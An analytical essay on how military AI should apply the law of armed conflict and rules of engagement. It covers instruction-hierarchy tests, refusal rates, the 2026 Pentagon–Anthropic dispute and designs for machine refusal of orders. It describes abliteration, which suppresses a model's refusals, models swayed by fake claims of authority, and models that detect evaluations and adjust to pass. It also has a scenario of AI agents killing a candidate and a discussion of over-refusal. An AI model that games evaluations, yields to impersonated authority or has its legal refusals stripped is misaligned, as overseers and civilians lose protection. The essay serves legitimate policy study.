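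A mission's rules of engagement would naturally go into the model's written instructions, because staff could replace them in seconds and read back the exact wording. To change a rule trained into the model's weights, someone has to retrain the model and then test it to see what else changed. The law of armed conflict seems to belong in the weights, since it changes slowly and no captain should be able to delete it.

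A language model is trained on treaties, military manuals, war novels and arguments on internet forums, and its weights do not store the law separately from the rest. Its developer then trains it to avoid harm, embarrassment and lawsuits, usually with civilian users in mind. If the model refuses to discuss explosives, the cause may be a treaty, the company's usage policy or a general tendency to avoid violent words, and nobody can tell which by inspecting the weights.

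Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, so that a system prompt takes priority over a user's message. Such training only makes a language model very likely to refuse a forbidden action, whereas Arkin's governor blocks one every time its inputs show a violation.

| Design | Where the law sits | Where the mission's rules sit | Who can edit the mission's rules | What happens when they disagree |
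|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | With the captain and crew | Partly in doctrine statements | The ship's operators | A person withholds permission to fire |
| Ethical governor | Long-term memory | Short-term memory | Staff preparing the mission | Any prohibition blocks the attack, unless an operator overrides it |
| Naval Postgraduate School | With the people who plan the mission | Constraints in the mission file | The planner | The vehicle takes a branch planned in advance |
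| AULA | Clauses that cite laws, plus officers' judgement | Signed clauses | The planner, with an officer's approval | Depends on drafting; the system may deny or escalate |
| Language model | The weights, mixed with company policy | Instructions | Whoever deploys the model | The model follows a learned ranking, which can fail |

The law of armed conflict could also go into the instructions, next to the rules of engagement. That would make it readable, but anyone able to update the casualty cut-off could also delete the ban on attacking prisoners.

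### How well models follow changed instructions

A force that gave models their rules of engagement as instructions would need the models to obey the latest valid instruction and ignore invalid ones. In tests from early 2025, Geng and colleagues gave six leading models system prompts and user instructions that conflicted (*Control Illusion*, 2025). The models often failed to put the system prompt first, even when the conflict was only about formatting. Claims of authority or expertise in the text influenced them more than the system prompt's official priority over the user did. A model with that weakness might loosen its rules for anyone who claimed to be a senior officer.

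In *IHEval*, a 2025 test of the same ability, the best open-weight model resolved only 48 percent of conflicts correctly. *MultiChallenge*, also from 2025, more closely resembled an operation in which the rules keep changing, because some of its long conversations required the model to remember an early instruction or track successive revisions to a text. The best model scored 41.4 percent.

All of those models are now well out of date, and training can improve this skill. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), OpenAI researchers trained a small model, GPT-5 mini, on conflicts between instructions of different rank. Its average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. That is a large gain, but following the wrong authority in about one of every 17 conflicts would be unacceptable for a soldier in an operations centre.

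These tests mostly use harmless tasks, such as writing in capital letters or keeping a password secret. They measure whether a model can tell which instruction ranks higher, but not whether it can handle a captain quoting a rule that a general replaced an hour earlier.

### How often models refuse military requests

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would answer legitimate military questions. Veterans of the US Army and special forces wrote the main set of questions. The researchers put them to 31 public models and three military ones, and counted outright refusals separately from evasive answers. The highest refusal rate for any model was 98.2 percent, and the highest rate of evasive answers was 21.3 percent.

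The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that develops military models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary models refuse too much. Still, a rate of 98.2 percent is hard to attribute to that interest alone. The questions asked only for information, so they did not test whether a model would refuse an order to attack. A model that will not explain how a mortar works could still approve a strike on a mortar if it were part of a drone's software and the request arrived as a list of coordinates.

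They then altered a military version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b using abliteration, a technique that finds and suppresses a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with refusing. The share of questions the model answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of about 2 percent in relative terms.

For a force that wants a model to answer its questions, this technique is effective and needs few resources. But it targets refusals regardless of the reason for them. A model that had learned to refuse orders to shoot prisoners could lose that refusal along with its reluctance to discuss mortars. Anyone who used the technique on a system meant to refuse unlawful orders would have to restore the legal limits elsewhere, most obviously in a separate check outside the model.

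In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi and colleagues (2025) gave eight leading models requests that plainly violated the law of armed conflict. Most models refused, but refusals were less reliable when requests used technical language or asked for computer code. Adding a standard safety instruction improved how well most of the models explained their refusals.

Neither study separates refusals made for legal reasons from those made for policy reasons. FitzGerald and colleagues used legitimate requests and counted every refusal as a failure, whether the model had misjudged the law or correctly followed its developer's policy. Mavi and colleagues used unlawful requests, so a model that refused everything to do with war would have done well. They also considered the models' explanations, which helps a little, but a model can cite the Geneva Conventions for a refusal it would have given anyway.

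A better test would change one fact at a time. Given the farm compound and a cut-off of zero, a model should refer the strike to the general. If a properly verified message then raises the cut-off to two, the model should stop citing the cut-off. If the mortar crew then drives away, leaving the broken mortar and the family behind, the model should refuse, give the law as its reason, and keep refusing when the next message raises the cut-off to 20.

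## Refusing only what the law forbids

If a model keeps refusing a strike however high the casualty cut-off is set, it is applying the law of armed conflict. Designers could build a system that refuses unlawful orders and carries out all others, leaving the rules of engagement and the commander's intent to the people who wrote them.

### Why stop at the law

No commander can waive the law of armed conflict, so a system that refuses to break it takes no power away from anyone. Neither the captain at the farm compound nor the general has the authority to order an attack on prisoners. But the general can lift the casualty cut-off by radio and may have done so a minute ago, so a system that enforces it can obstruct the officer whose rule it is.

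The law also changes slowly. A drone that has been out of contact for a week may be working from cancelled rules of engagement, but the ban on attacking people who have surrendered will still be in force. When lawyers revise their reading of the law, as the US Defense Department did in its 2023 manual, developers usually have time to retest the software.

Accountability is another reason. Generals and ministers decide how much to restrain their troops beyond what the law requires, and they answer for the results. A programmer who added further limits would be making the same kind of decision, though no one appointed them to make it.

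*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, especially in government, should have to refuse illegal orders, and should also refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The alternative is an "AI henchman", an agent that works loyally for its user and breaks the law whenever that helps and the risk of getting caught is low enough.

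Their main worry is how governments could use AI henchmen. The threat of prison can deter a soldier from obeying an illegal order, but it does not deter software. An elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would currently need soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some would refuse orders that AI henchmen would carry out.

One of their fictional scenarios is set in 2032. A president in a close election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the rival candidate, an order a human soldier would have had a duty to disobey. The agents learn that the candidate will cross a bridge in a self-driving bus. They hack the bus, steer it off the bridge, and make the attack look like the work of foreign hackers.

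Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), whose contributors include three of the proposal's four authors, lists the advantages of building law into AI systems instead of moral values. Laws are made through democratic processes, collected in a small set of official texts, and usually more precise than moral principles, and courts can settle disputes about them.

Some of these advantages are smaller in war. Customary law has no official text, "excessive" is hardly more precise than "wrong", and courts seldom rule on targeting decisions. War weakens the legitimacy argument less, because every state has accepted the Geneva Conventions, and no comparable list of moral principles has that support.

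### How sure the system must be

The most cautious design copies the soldier's duty, so the system refuses only manifestly unlawful orders. A commander could then rely on it in every case where reasonable people might disagree. But this test depends on whoever receives the order being able to see what is happening. The soldiers at My Lai could see that they were shooting at women and children, whereas a drone may receive only a set of coordinates, which would not make it obvious that an order was illegal.

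The test is also lenient because most soldiers are not lawyers and have no time to look up the law. That reason does not apply to software, which can search a law of war manual in a second.

Under a wider design, the system refuses any order it judges unlawful, even if the unlawfulness is not obvious. The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues could fit either design. They do not insist on perfect obedience to every law, and they accept that an agent should perhaps sometimes take an action it thinks may be illegal. They leave the question of how much legal risk it may take to later research.

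Answering that question means choosing a threshold, *t*. The system refuses an order when *p*, its estimate of the probability that the order is unlawful, is greater than *t*. If the system is meant to refuse only manifestly unlawful orders, *t* is close to 1. In the wider design, it might be 0.5 or lower.

Suppose, for illustration, that a force issues 1,000 strike orders, of which 20 are unlawful. With a low threshold for refusal, the system refuses 18 of the unlawful orders but also 49 (5 percent) of the lawful ones, so nearly three quarters of its refusals are mistakes. With a higher threshold, it wrongly refuses only 5 lawful orders but catches only 10 unlawful ones. Two thirds of its refusals are then correct, but ten unlawful strikes go ahead instead of two.

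Because most orders in a disciplined force are lawful, even an accurate system will wrongly refuse many of them if its threshold for refusing is low. In a force whose commanders often gave unlawful orders, the same system's refusals would be right far more often. Wrongful refusals can be deadly, and the Lawfare proceedings give the example of a weapon that endangers the troops relying on it by mistakenly refusing to engage a lawful target.

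Copies of one system also make the same mistakes. An army lawyer who misreads the law gives bad advice to one unit, but a misreading built into a drone's software affects every drone of that type. O'Keefe and colleagues see a similar danger in letting a single judge change how all law-following agents interpret a law. They suggest that a panel of judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first.

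### Minimally just AI

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a much narrower design that avoids most legal judgement. Their "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, has a short list of things it must not attack: legally protected symbols, such as the Red Cross, and sites, and people who are surrendering or otherwise out of the fight. They contrast it with "maximally-just" AI, such as Arkin's ethical governor, which is meant to reason about everything the law and the rules of engagement permit.

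In this design, people choose the target and send it to the weapon, which then checks the target area with its own sensors. If the weapon detects a protected object or behaviour that the targeting staff did not expect, it disobeys the order, follows a failsafe instruction and logs the event. The software can stop an attack but cannot start one, so if it mistakenly detects a red cross, the force loses a lawful strike but kills nobody it did not already intend to attack.

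An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, which the law already forbids, and that staff could expose it by checking the location with the Red Cross. They also limit refusals to unexpected symbols, so if staff already know that the cross is false, they can order the strike and the weapon will not abort. This is a sensible answer to perfidy, but it lets anyone who can mark a symbol as expected switch off the refusal.

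Image recognition can also fail. Researchers put markings that looked like wear and tear on stop signs, and a recognition program classified every one as a 45 mph speed-limit sign. Similar markings might keep a program from recognizing a red cross. Galliott and Scholz point to a second group, whose program first located the sign in the scene and then classified it correctly every time. Those experiments date from 2017 and 2018, and a road sign is easier to recognize than a faded emblem seen through smoke.

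A later chapter, *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (Galliott and Scholz, 2020), lists complacency and a transfer of responsibility among the potential consequences of MinAI. Officers who expect the weapon to catch their mistakes may check less carefully. The weapon would not make up for this, because it checks for only a few of the things that officers should be checking.

The list leaves out most civilians, who have no emblem on their clothes or houses. A MinAI weapon might have fired on the villagers of My Lai, and it would not have refused to steer the candidate's bus off the bridge. Galliott and Scholz hope AI could prevent accidents such as the one in which a guided bomb aimed at a railway bridge hit a passing passenger train. To prevent that accident, the weapon would have to recognise a train as well as protected symbols.

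No general rule of war requires a weapon to refuse anything. According to the Lawfare proceedings, the law of armed conflict mostly regulates how states use weapons, not how engineers design them. The International Court of Justice looked mainly at the circumstances of use even in its opinion on nuclear weapons. The proceedings argue that design rules make sense where a state cannot supervise an AI system closely enough to keep its use lawful. Galliott and Scholz would start with Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which obliges its parties to review the legality of new weapons. They suggest that the ability to recognise and spare protected objects could become a recommended standard in those reviews.

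### Proportionality and precautions

A system that refuses only unlawful orders has to apply the two duties that depend most on judgement, proportionality and distinction. The Lawfare proceedings quote German guidance that military advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract. According to a study they also quote, states often regard the conduct that makes a civilian a direct participant in hostilities as "undefined and largely undefinable".

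Galliott and Scholz respond by leaving proportionality out. They argue that reasoning about it is often difficult and that a more complex system creates more opportunities for fatal errors. Their weapon would therefore attack a lookout in a crowded block of flats if the targeting staff ordered it to. They rely on the staff to have already weighed the harm.

A system that refuses manifestly unlawful orders could refuse clearly disproportionate attacks and leave the other cases to people. It is clear without a precise scale, for example, that an attacker may not destroy a block of flats full of people to kill one lookout. The Rome Statute similarly makes a disproportionate attack in a war between states a war crime only if the attacker knows that the harm would be "clearly excessive".

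Failures of precaution are harder for the system to catch. An order to strike a house looks the same whether or not anyone has checked who is inside. When US forces attacked Iraqi leaders in 2003 using satellite-phone positions, the orders may have looked ordinary to the crews who received them.

For the wider design, a paper by O'Keefe and colleagues argues that language models can read the law as lawyers wrote it. Earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, which is hopeless for a word like "excessive". In a 2023 test that the paper cites, GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time, although models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. Today's models are far stronger, so reading the law is no longer the main obstacle.

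Getting the facts is a bigger problem. To judge the strike on the farm compound, a model needs information about how many people are inside and how much it matters to silence this mortar today. The mortar's importance depends on the general's plans, which the drone may not have. Even with perfect facts, nobody can look up whether two deaths are excessive. Developers can train a model to match the judgments of a panel of military lawyers, but if the lawyers disagree, a higher agreement score may only show that the model has learned the majority's habits.

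The model could judge whether an order is lawful by predicting how a court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues find this appealing but note that many rules that bind governments will probably never come before a court. They would also forbid the model from counting on bribed judges, hidden evidence or a presidential pardon. Excluding pardons matters for soldiers because a model that predicted only whether someone would go to prison could treat a pardoned crime as lawful. President Trump pardoned Clint Lorance for the killings in Kandahar, for example, but the pardon did not make them lawful.

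*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) raises a different objection, that a system trained on the letter of the law may find actions that satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose. A drone that must not shoot anyone who surrenders could learn to fire before people have time to raise their hands. To follow the spirit of the law, the drone would have to understand why the rule exists, and Hernandez Delgado argues that this brings back the arguments about values that law-following AI was supposed to avoid.

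She also doubts that a system that behaves well in tests would do so in combat, where it is watched less closely. Some models have recognised that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour to pass. She proposes benchmarks to detect such changes, along with monitoring after deployment. This objection applies to any trained refusal, whether it is based on a treaty or a general's order, so it is a reason to add separate checks rather than to prefer another standard.

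A partial solution is for the system to check the work that goes into a legal judgement. It can refuse to fire if nobody has verified the target, if no estimate of civilian harm exists, or if the latest image shows people the estimate did not count. If an order's legality is doubtful, it can refer the question to a lawyer, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for hard cases. There is time to do this when the captain has until dusk, but not when a missile is seconds away from a ship.

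These checks would catch many careless strikes, but not an officer who fills in every form and lies about the target's value.

### The farm compound under each design

The captain's order passes every version of the legal test, since the force's lawyers consider the strike lawful and the compound has no protected symbol. The drone fires without waiting for the general's approval because it enforces only the law of armed conflict.

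Two people may have died because the captain ignored a rule written to protect people like them, although nobody has committed a war crime. The general finds out only afterwards and can then discipline the captain, which may prevent another such strike but doesn't help the family.

The designs give different answers when the facts change.

| Situation | Refuses manifestly unlawful orders | Refuses anything it judges unlawful | MinAI |
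|---|---|---|---|
| The original strike | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| The crew has left a broken mortar behind, and the family is home | Refuses if the facts are plain | Refuses | Fires |
| The crew raises its hands | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| An ambulance unexpectedly parks beside the mortar | Probably fires | Weighs the added harm | Refuses |
| An order to kill a rival candidate | Refuses | Refuses | Obeys |

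MinAI is stricter than the law in the ambulance case. The law forbids targeting the ambulance, but its proportionality rule can sometimes allow a strike on a military target beside it. So a short list of clear cases can block lawful attacks and still miss many unlawful ones.

The original strike also shows that "what the law forbids" is ambiguous. In countries where rules of engagement are lawful commands, breaking them is an offence under military law. The captain may then be ordering the drone to help commit an offence, even though the strike complies with the Geneva Conventions. A system built to follow all laws would have to refuse, so domestic law would make it apply the casualty cut-off after all.

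O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to basic laws, such as criminal and constitutional law, but have not settled which other laws their agents should follow. Designers who want to leave policy to commanders therefore have to specify the law of armed conflict and other basic prohibitions, such as the law against murder. If they write only "the law", the system may enforce every standing order in the army.

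### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" order

In 2026 the US military and its AI suppliers had a similar dispute over whether a company could forbid military uses that the law allows. The dispute was about contracts as well as software.

An AI strategy memorandum dated 9 January from the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

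The rest of the memorandum is mostly about speed. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Defense One (2026) interpreted Hegseth's memorandum to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard that applies to any use of force. This is right about suppliers' restrictions, which Hegseth was removing. But the memorandum did not repeal the department's own directive on autonomous weapons, and commanders could still issue rules of engagement stricter than the law.

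"Any lawful use" and the standard that O'Keefe and colleagues propose both make the law the only limit, but they differ over who applies it. Under the contract language, the department's own lawyers will normally decide which uses are lawful. A law-following agent would make its own assessment and could refuse an order that those lawyers had approved.

The president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a statute requiring law-following agents might unconstitutionally intrude on that power if the agents refused to accept the president's interpretation. A human officer who faces the same conflict can resign.

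### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic as the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, where officials used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation.

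The company wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

US law does not ban autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's first limit went beyond the law. The second went only partly beyond it, since some domestic surveillance is already illegal. Both were much narrower than a general power to approve missions. Neither would have stopped the strike on the farm compound if a captain had ordered it and a human operator had controlled the weapon.

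On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement about the dispute. He said the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems and to label the company a "supply chain risk", a term it had previously reserved for US adversaries. He said officials had also threatened to force Anthropic to drop its safeguards by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei called these last two threats "inherently contradictory", because the label implied that Claude was a danger to national security and using the Act implied that Claude was essential to it.

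The department carried out its threat to label the company. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the letter had arrived on 4 March and that Anthropic would challenge the designation in court. Amodei read the designation as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, so most customers could continue as before.

### OpenAI's contract

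OpenAI accepted, with conditions, the language that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* reproduces the main clause, which lets the department use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety procedures. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Nor may it make other high-stakes decisions for which the same rules require human approval.

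This clause adds no limit on autonomous weapons beyond those the government has already imposed on itself, although it reads as if it does. If the department drops a policy that requires human control, and no law or regulation requires it, the clause will not require it either. Anthropic's proposed limit would have stayed in place after such a change.

OpenAI added limits that no law requires, but it built them into how it delivers the product instead of listing forbidden missions. It runs the models only in the cloud and keeps them off "edge devices" (hardware in the field, such as drones), where someone could use them in autonomous weapons. It also operates its own safety software and does not supply models without safety training.

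Under this arrangement, the department and OpenAI could still disagree if OpenAI's safety software blocked a lawful request. The department could cite the words "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI could cite the safety procedures mentioned in the same sentence.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026) ask in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* which version of the law such a contract refers to. OpenAI's contract cites the autonomous weapons directive dated 25 January 2023 when it requires testing before deployment, which could tie that requirement to the 2023 text. The part about human control has no date, and the natural reading is that it follows the department's policy as it changes.

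### The June order and the court rulings

In June 2026 the White House issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, directing the department to update the autonomous weapons directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring summarizes the memorandum in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

The June memorandum also directed agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. It rescinded a memorandum on AI in national security that President Biden signed in October 2024. A supplier that insists on its own limits now risks losing its contracts, and the government policy that its contract refers to may change every year.

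Anthropic had meanwhile sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. According to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a federal district court declared the department's measures unlawful in late March and blocked them with a preliminary injunction. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one of the designations illegal. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

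The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on the other designation by a two-to-one vote. On 25 September it upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued integration into its systems a national security risk covered by the law.

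The September ruling supports restrictions on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic disagreed with the decision and was considering further review. The rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier, and neither makes it illegal for a company to ask for limits stricter than the law requires. But if a company insists on such limits, the Pentagon may be able to keep its products out of other firms' defense work as well as the military's own.

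### Who may add limits above the law

The department's position follows from the argument about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither voters nor Congress chose Anthropic's executives. A supplier is also outside the chain of command. When the casualty cut-off blocks a strike, the captain can call the general, but if a software licence blocked it, the captain would have to call the company's lawyers, who have no responsibility for the troops under fire.

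Anthropic argued that a supplier could decline to provide its product for two particular uses, which is a weaker claim than a right to decide how the military fights. A customer who dislikes the terms can buy from someone else, as the department did. It would be hard to object if the government had only cancelled the contract, but the supply chain designation also affected what other companies could use.

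Extra limits may also be justified when the law is out of date. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may be inadequate where an action is harmless if a human does it but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, an analyst who reads a stranger's public posts does little damage, but a surveillance system that reads everyone's posts and links them to people's movements gives a government a new kind of power, even if each step is lawful.

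This argument does not show that a company should fill the gap. Anthropic's limits would have applied only to Anthropic's models, and the department could avoid them by changing supplier. Congress could set a limit for every supplier. If it passed a law requiring a human decision before an AI system attacks a person, "any lawful use" would no longer include fully autonomous attacks on people, and a system built to refuse only unlawful orders would have to refuse them.

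## Refusing what the rules of engagement forbid

A drone that enforces only the law of armed conflict will carry out the captain's order to strike the farm compound, although the rules of engagement leave that decision to the general. Designers could prevent this by having the drone check orders against the rules of engagement too.

### Why enforce the mission's rules

Many rules of engagement, such as the casualty cut-off, are easier for a program to check than the law.

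The rules also reflect political decisions that the officer on the spot may not know about. Suppose a government keeps its aircraft 20 miles from a border because it is negotiating with the country on the other side. A pilot who flies closer could wreck the talks without breaking the law of war. A system can enforce the limit without any information about the talks.

Where rules of engagement are lawful commands, a local order to break them also conflicts with a higher order. According to *MCM Article 92*, an extract from the US manual for courts-martial, a general order is unlawful if it is contrary to "lawful superior orders". Captains don't normally issue general orders, but an officer also needs authority to give an individual order. The captain has no authority to approve a strike expected to kill civilians, so the order may be invalid even though the strike would comply with the Geneva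 Conventions.

Military courts have considered what a subordinate should do when two orders conflict. In *United States v. Hill*, a court quoted a 1969 ruling that the military cannot prosecute someone for choosing between two orders when it is impossible to obey both. The court found that Hill faced no such dilemma, because an order enforcing the commanding officer's orders took precedence over the duty to report for regular work.

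US Navy regulations initially favor the newer order. *Publishing And Posting Orders And Regulations* says that enlisted sailors who receive an order that changes an earlier one from another superior must immediately tell the person who gave the new order. If that person insists, they must obey, then report to the first superior as soon as practicable. This is sensible for most of sailors' daily work. In an air strike, however, the general would learn of the conflicting orders after the family was dead. A drone with a working data link could report them to the general before firing.

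### Vestner's proposal

In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy argues that rules of engagement are well suited to regulating military AI. International law gives no specific guidance on military AI, so armed forces need another way to turn general principles into instructions. Vestner says these instructions should be holistic, specific, and concrete yet flexible.

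Vestner uses "holistic" to mean covering more than law and tactics. Rules of engagement already do this, and drafters could add ethical limits, such as how much error a system may make. The rules can be specific because an army can write one set for an autonomous weapon and another for software that manages medical care. They are concrete because drafters write them for a particular mission. They are flexible because they usually come with a letter of authority, which names the commanders at each level who may change them. Vestner thinks this flexibility would be particularly useful for AI systems that learn from new inputs.

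He says such rules could, for example, list the areas and tasks for which operators may use a system, and specify whether a human must control it directly, share control with it or only supervise it. They could set time limits, require the system to flag unexpected events, and specify when a commander must get legal advice. If an algorithm developed new features, the rules could require another legal review. They could also limit an operator's authority, so that decisions about situations the system had not been tested for would go up the chain of command.

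Most of these rules are addressed to people. An operator can obey a rule against using a drone east of a river even if the drone's software doesn't contain it. Vestner comes closest to discussing machine refusal when he suggests preset instructions not to engage particular targets, but he doesn't discuss what the system should do if a captain then orders it to engage one. *From Strategy to Orders* (Vestner, 2023) identified the interaction between human operators and AI as the core issue in bringing AI into military operations, and an order like the captain's is a hard case of that interaction.

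The flexibility that Vestner values also makes the rules harder for a system to enforce. A letter of authority helps a drone only if the drone has the current version and can verify who is speaking.

### The robot rules of engagement

Grimal and Pollard propose that the machine itself should check orders, using a test they call "robot rules of engagement". The test is a procedure for examining any order, and a mission's actual rules of engagement are only one of its inputs. The machine could be a missile that detects a hospital beside its target and turns away, or unarmed software in a headquarters that monitors the orders passing through.

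They began by comparing when soldiers in nine countries must disobey an order. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Philippines ask soldiers only to distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones. French doctrine refers soldiers to the customs of war and to treaties, and the Republic of the Congo's doctrine is similar. Australian soldiers who receive an ambiguous order should ask for clarification, and must follow the law of armed conflict if they can't get any. Canada describes a manifestly unlawful order as one that "shocks the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person".

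Germany has some of the widest exceptions to the duty to obey, covering orders that violate human dignity or are of no use to the service. The constitution of the Democratic Republic of the Congo also frees people from having to obey an order that manifestly violates human rights, public freedoms or morality. The categories are rough. Grimal and Pollard, for example, call Canada's doctrine wide in their text but put it in the middle group in their chart.

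They combined these duties with each country's approach to precautions, and got three "tracks" that a programmer could follow.

| Track | Precautions before an attack | Orders to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable ones, taking the wider mission into account | Manifestly unlawful orders |
| 2 | Everything practicable in the circumstances | Any order that would breach the customs of war or an applicable treaty |
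| 3 | All necessary ones, always using the weapon and tactic that minimise civilian harm | Unlawful orders, and possibly those that violate human dignity, have little chance of success or conflict with national policy |

Grimal and Pollard reject Track 1 because it lets the wider mission outweigh the protection of civilians. They find Track 3 too rigid about weapons. In their example, a soldier has two grenades, one ordinary and one that can assess the risk to civilians before it explodes. The soldier may want to save the second for a crowded district further on, but Track 3 would require using it straight away. They also think that no one can turn human dignity into code, and that war is undignified anyway. They base their own test on the law and the rules of engagement, and take elements from all three tracks.

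It has four stages, which they call systems. System 1 authenticates the order, for example by confirming that a pilot has logged in. System 2 checks whether the target is military, whether the attack is proportionate and whether the attacker has taken all practicable precautions, and repeats these checks throughout the attack. System 3 compares the order with the wider body of law and with national doctrine, a term they use interchangeably with rules of engagement. It also looks for signs that the person giving the order is motivated by revenge or self-preservation. System 4 either refuses the order or lets it proceed, with further checks if necessary.

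Their flowchart gets the proportionality test wrong in two ways, and a drone programmed from it would be dangerous. The proportionality box tests whether "the value of the target" is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, when it should test whether the harm to civilians is. The drone then refuses the order if the answer is no, so even with the question corrected, it would refuse proportionate attacks and allow excessive ones. The article's text describes proportionality correctly, so this is surely a drafting slip, but a programmer might well work from the flowchart.

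A refusal can take three forms. In passive refusal, the machine reports its findings to the person who gave the order and lets that person give a similar one. In active refusal, it rejects the order at once but still allows similar orders. In preventative refusal, it rejects the order and adds safeguards to stop anyone from issuing similar ones. Grimal and Pollard would usually start with active refusal and a request for clarification if the machine couldn't authenticate an order.

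In one of their scenarios, a command system tells a humanoid robot to secure a block of buildings and get information "by any means necessary". If the robot can't get clarification, it must read this as any lawful means. It must refuse to torture prisoners even if national doctrine allows torture. Doctrine can add detail to a treaty, but the robot may not use it to weaken one.

In another scenario, involving a fighter pilot in a dogfight, Grimal and Pollard suggest that System 3 may be unnecessary because everything happens so fast. But System 3 is the stage that would detect a no-fly zone. A computer can compare an aircraft's position with a map far faster than it can assess proportionality, so it makes little sense to drop the whole stage to save time. Designers could keep the quick checks on the rules of engagement and skip the slow ones.

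### Rejecting a lawful order

Grimal and Pollard want the machine to reject two kinds of orders even when they comply with the law of armed conflict: orders that break the rules of engagement and orders that result from human failings. The case for refusing the first kind is much stronger.

When an order breaks a rule of engagement, the machine can cite a document and the officer who approved it. It is enforcing that officer's decision over an order from someone with less authority. But no document records a captain's motives, and Grimal and Pollard don't explain how the machine would detect that an order was motivated by revenge.

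Revenge alone doesn't make a strike unlawful. Suppose the mortar crew killed the captain's friend yesterday. The captain may hate the crew, but the strike may still be proportionate, necessary and within the rules. US military law has a narrow exception that supports Grimal and Pollard's argument: disobeying an order is not punishable if the order's sole object is a private end. But a strike that also opens the road has a military purpose, so the exception doesn't apply.

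A vengeful captain might exaggerate the target's importance or play down the risk to the family, so the drone would have good reason to ask for a second opinion on those estimates. It can do this without deciding what the captain feels.

Treating self-preservation as an error is riskier. Soldiers have a right to defend themselves, and a platoon leader calling for artillery during an ambush is trying to stay alive. A machine that discounted such requests would deny help to the people with the strongest claim to it.

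### The battle of Ganjgal

On 8 September 2009, about 90 Afghan troops and border police and a dozen US trainers moved up the Ganjgal valley in Afghanistan's Kunar province. They planned to search a village and then meet its elders, who had publicly disavowed the Taliban. Insurgents ambushed them just after dawn. Five Americans, eight Afghan troops and an interpreter died, including one American who died in hospital a month later.

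The trapped troops repeatedly asked for artillery and helicopters. The Washington Examiner's *Kunar Attack Raises Questions About Rules of Engagement* gives a timeline from Jonathan Landay, a McClatchy reporter who was with them. The fighting began at 5:30 a.m., they first requested support at 5:50, and attack helicopters arrived at about 7:10.

Some survivors blamed restrictions on the use of force. Amore's *Rules of Engagement* quotes Dakota Meyer, a Marine who received the Medal of Honor for his part in the battle. Meyer heard the operations centre tell Lieutenant Michael Johnson, who died in the battle, that the target was too close to the village. Captain William Swenson told investigators that General McChrystal's tactical directive, then two months old, had made leaders reluctant to approve difficult fire missions. He also complained that the power to approve fire lay "at an echelon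 above reality". Swenson's statements appear in the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Oversight Review of United States Forces-Afghanistan (USFOR-A) Investigation* (2013), which dealt with his Medal of Honor nomination and did not examine the battle.

Commentators took up the same explanation. The day after the ambush, Long War Journal (2009) predicted that it would raise more questions about restrictive rules of engagement. In February 2010, a New York Times op-ed used the battle as evidence against McChrystal's limits on air strikes. *Ganjgal Report Leaked* (2010), a post on Military.com, replied that the official investigation had blamed incompetent officers instead.

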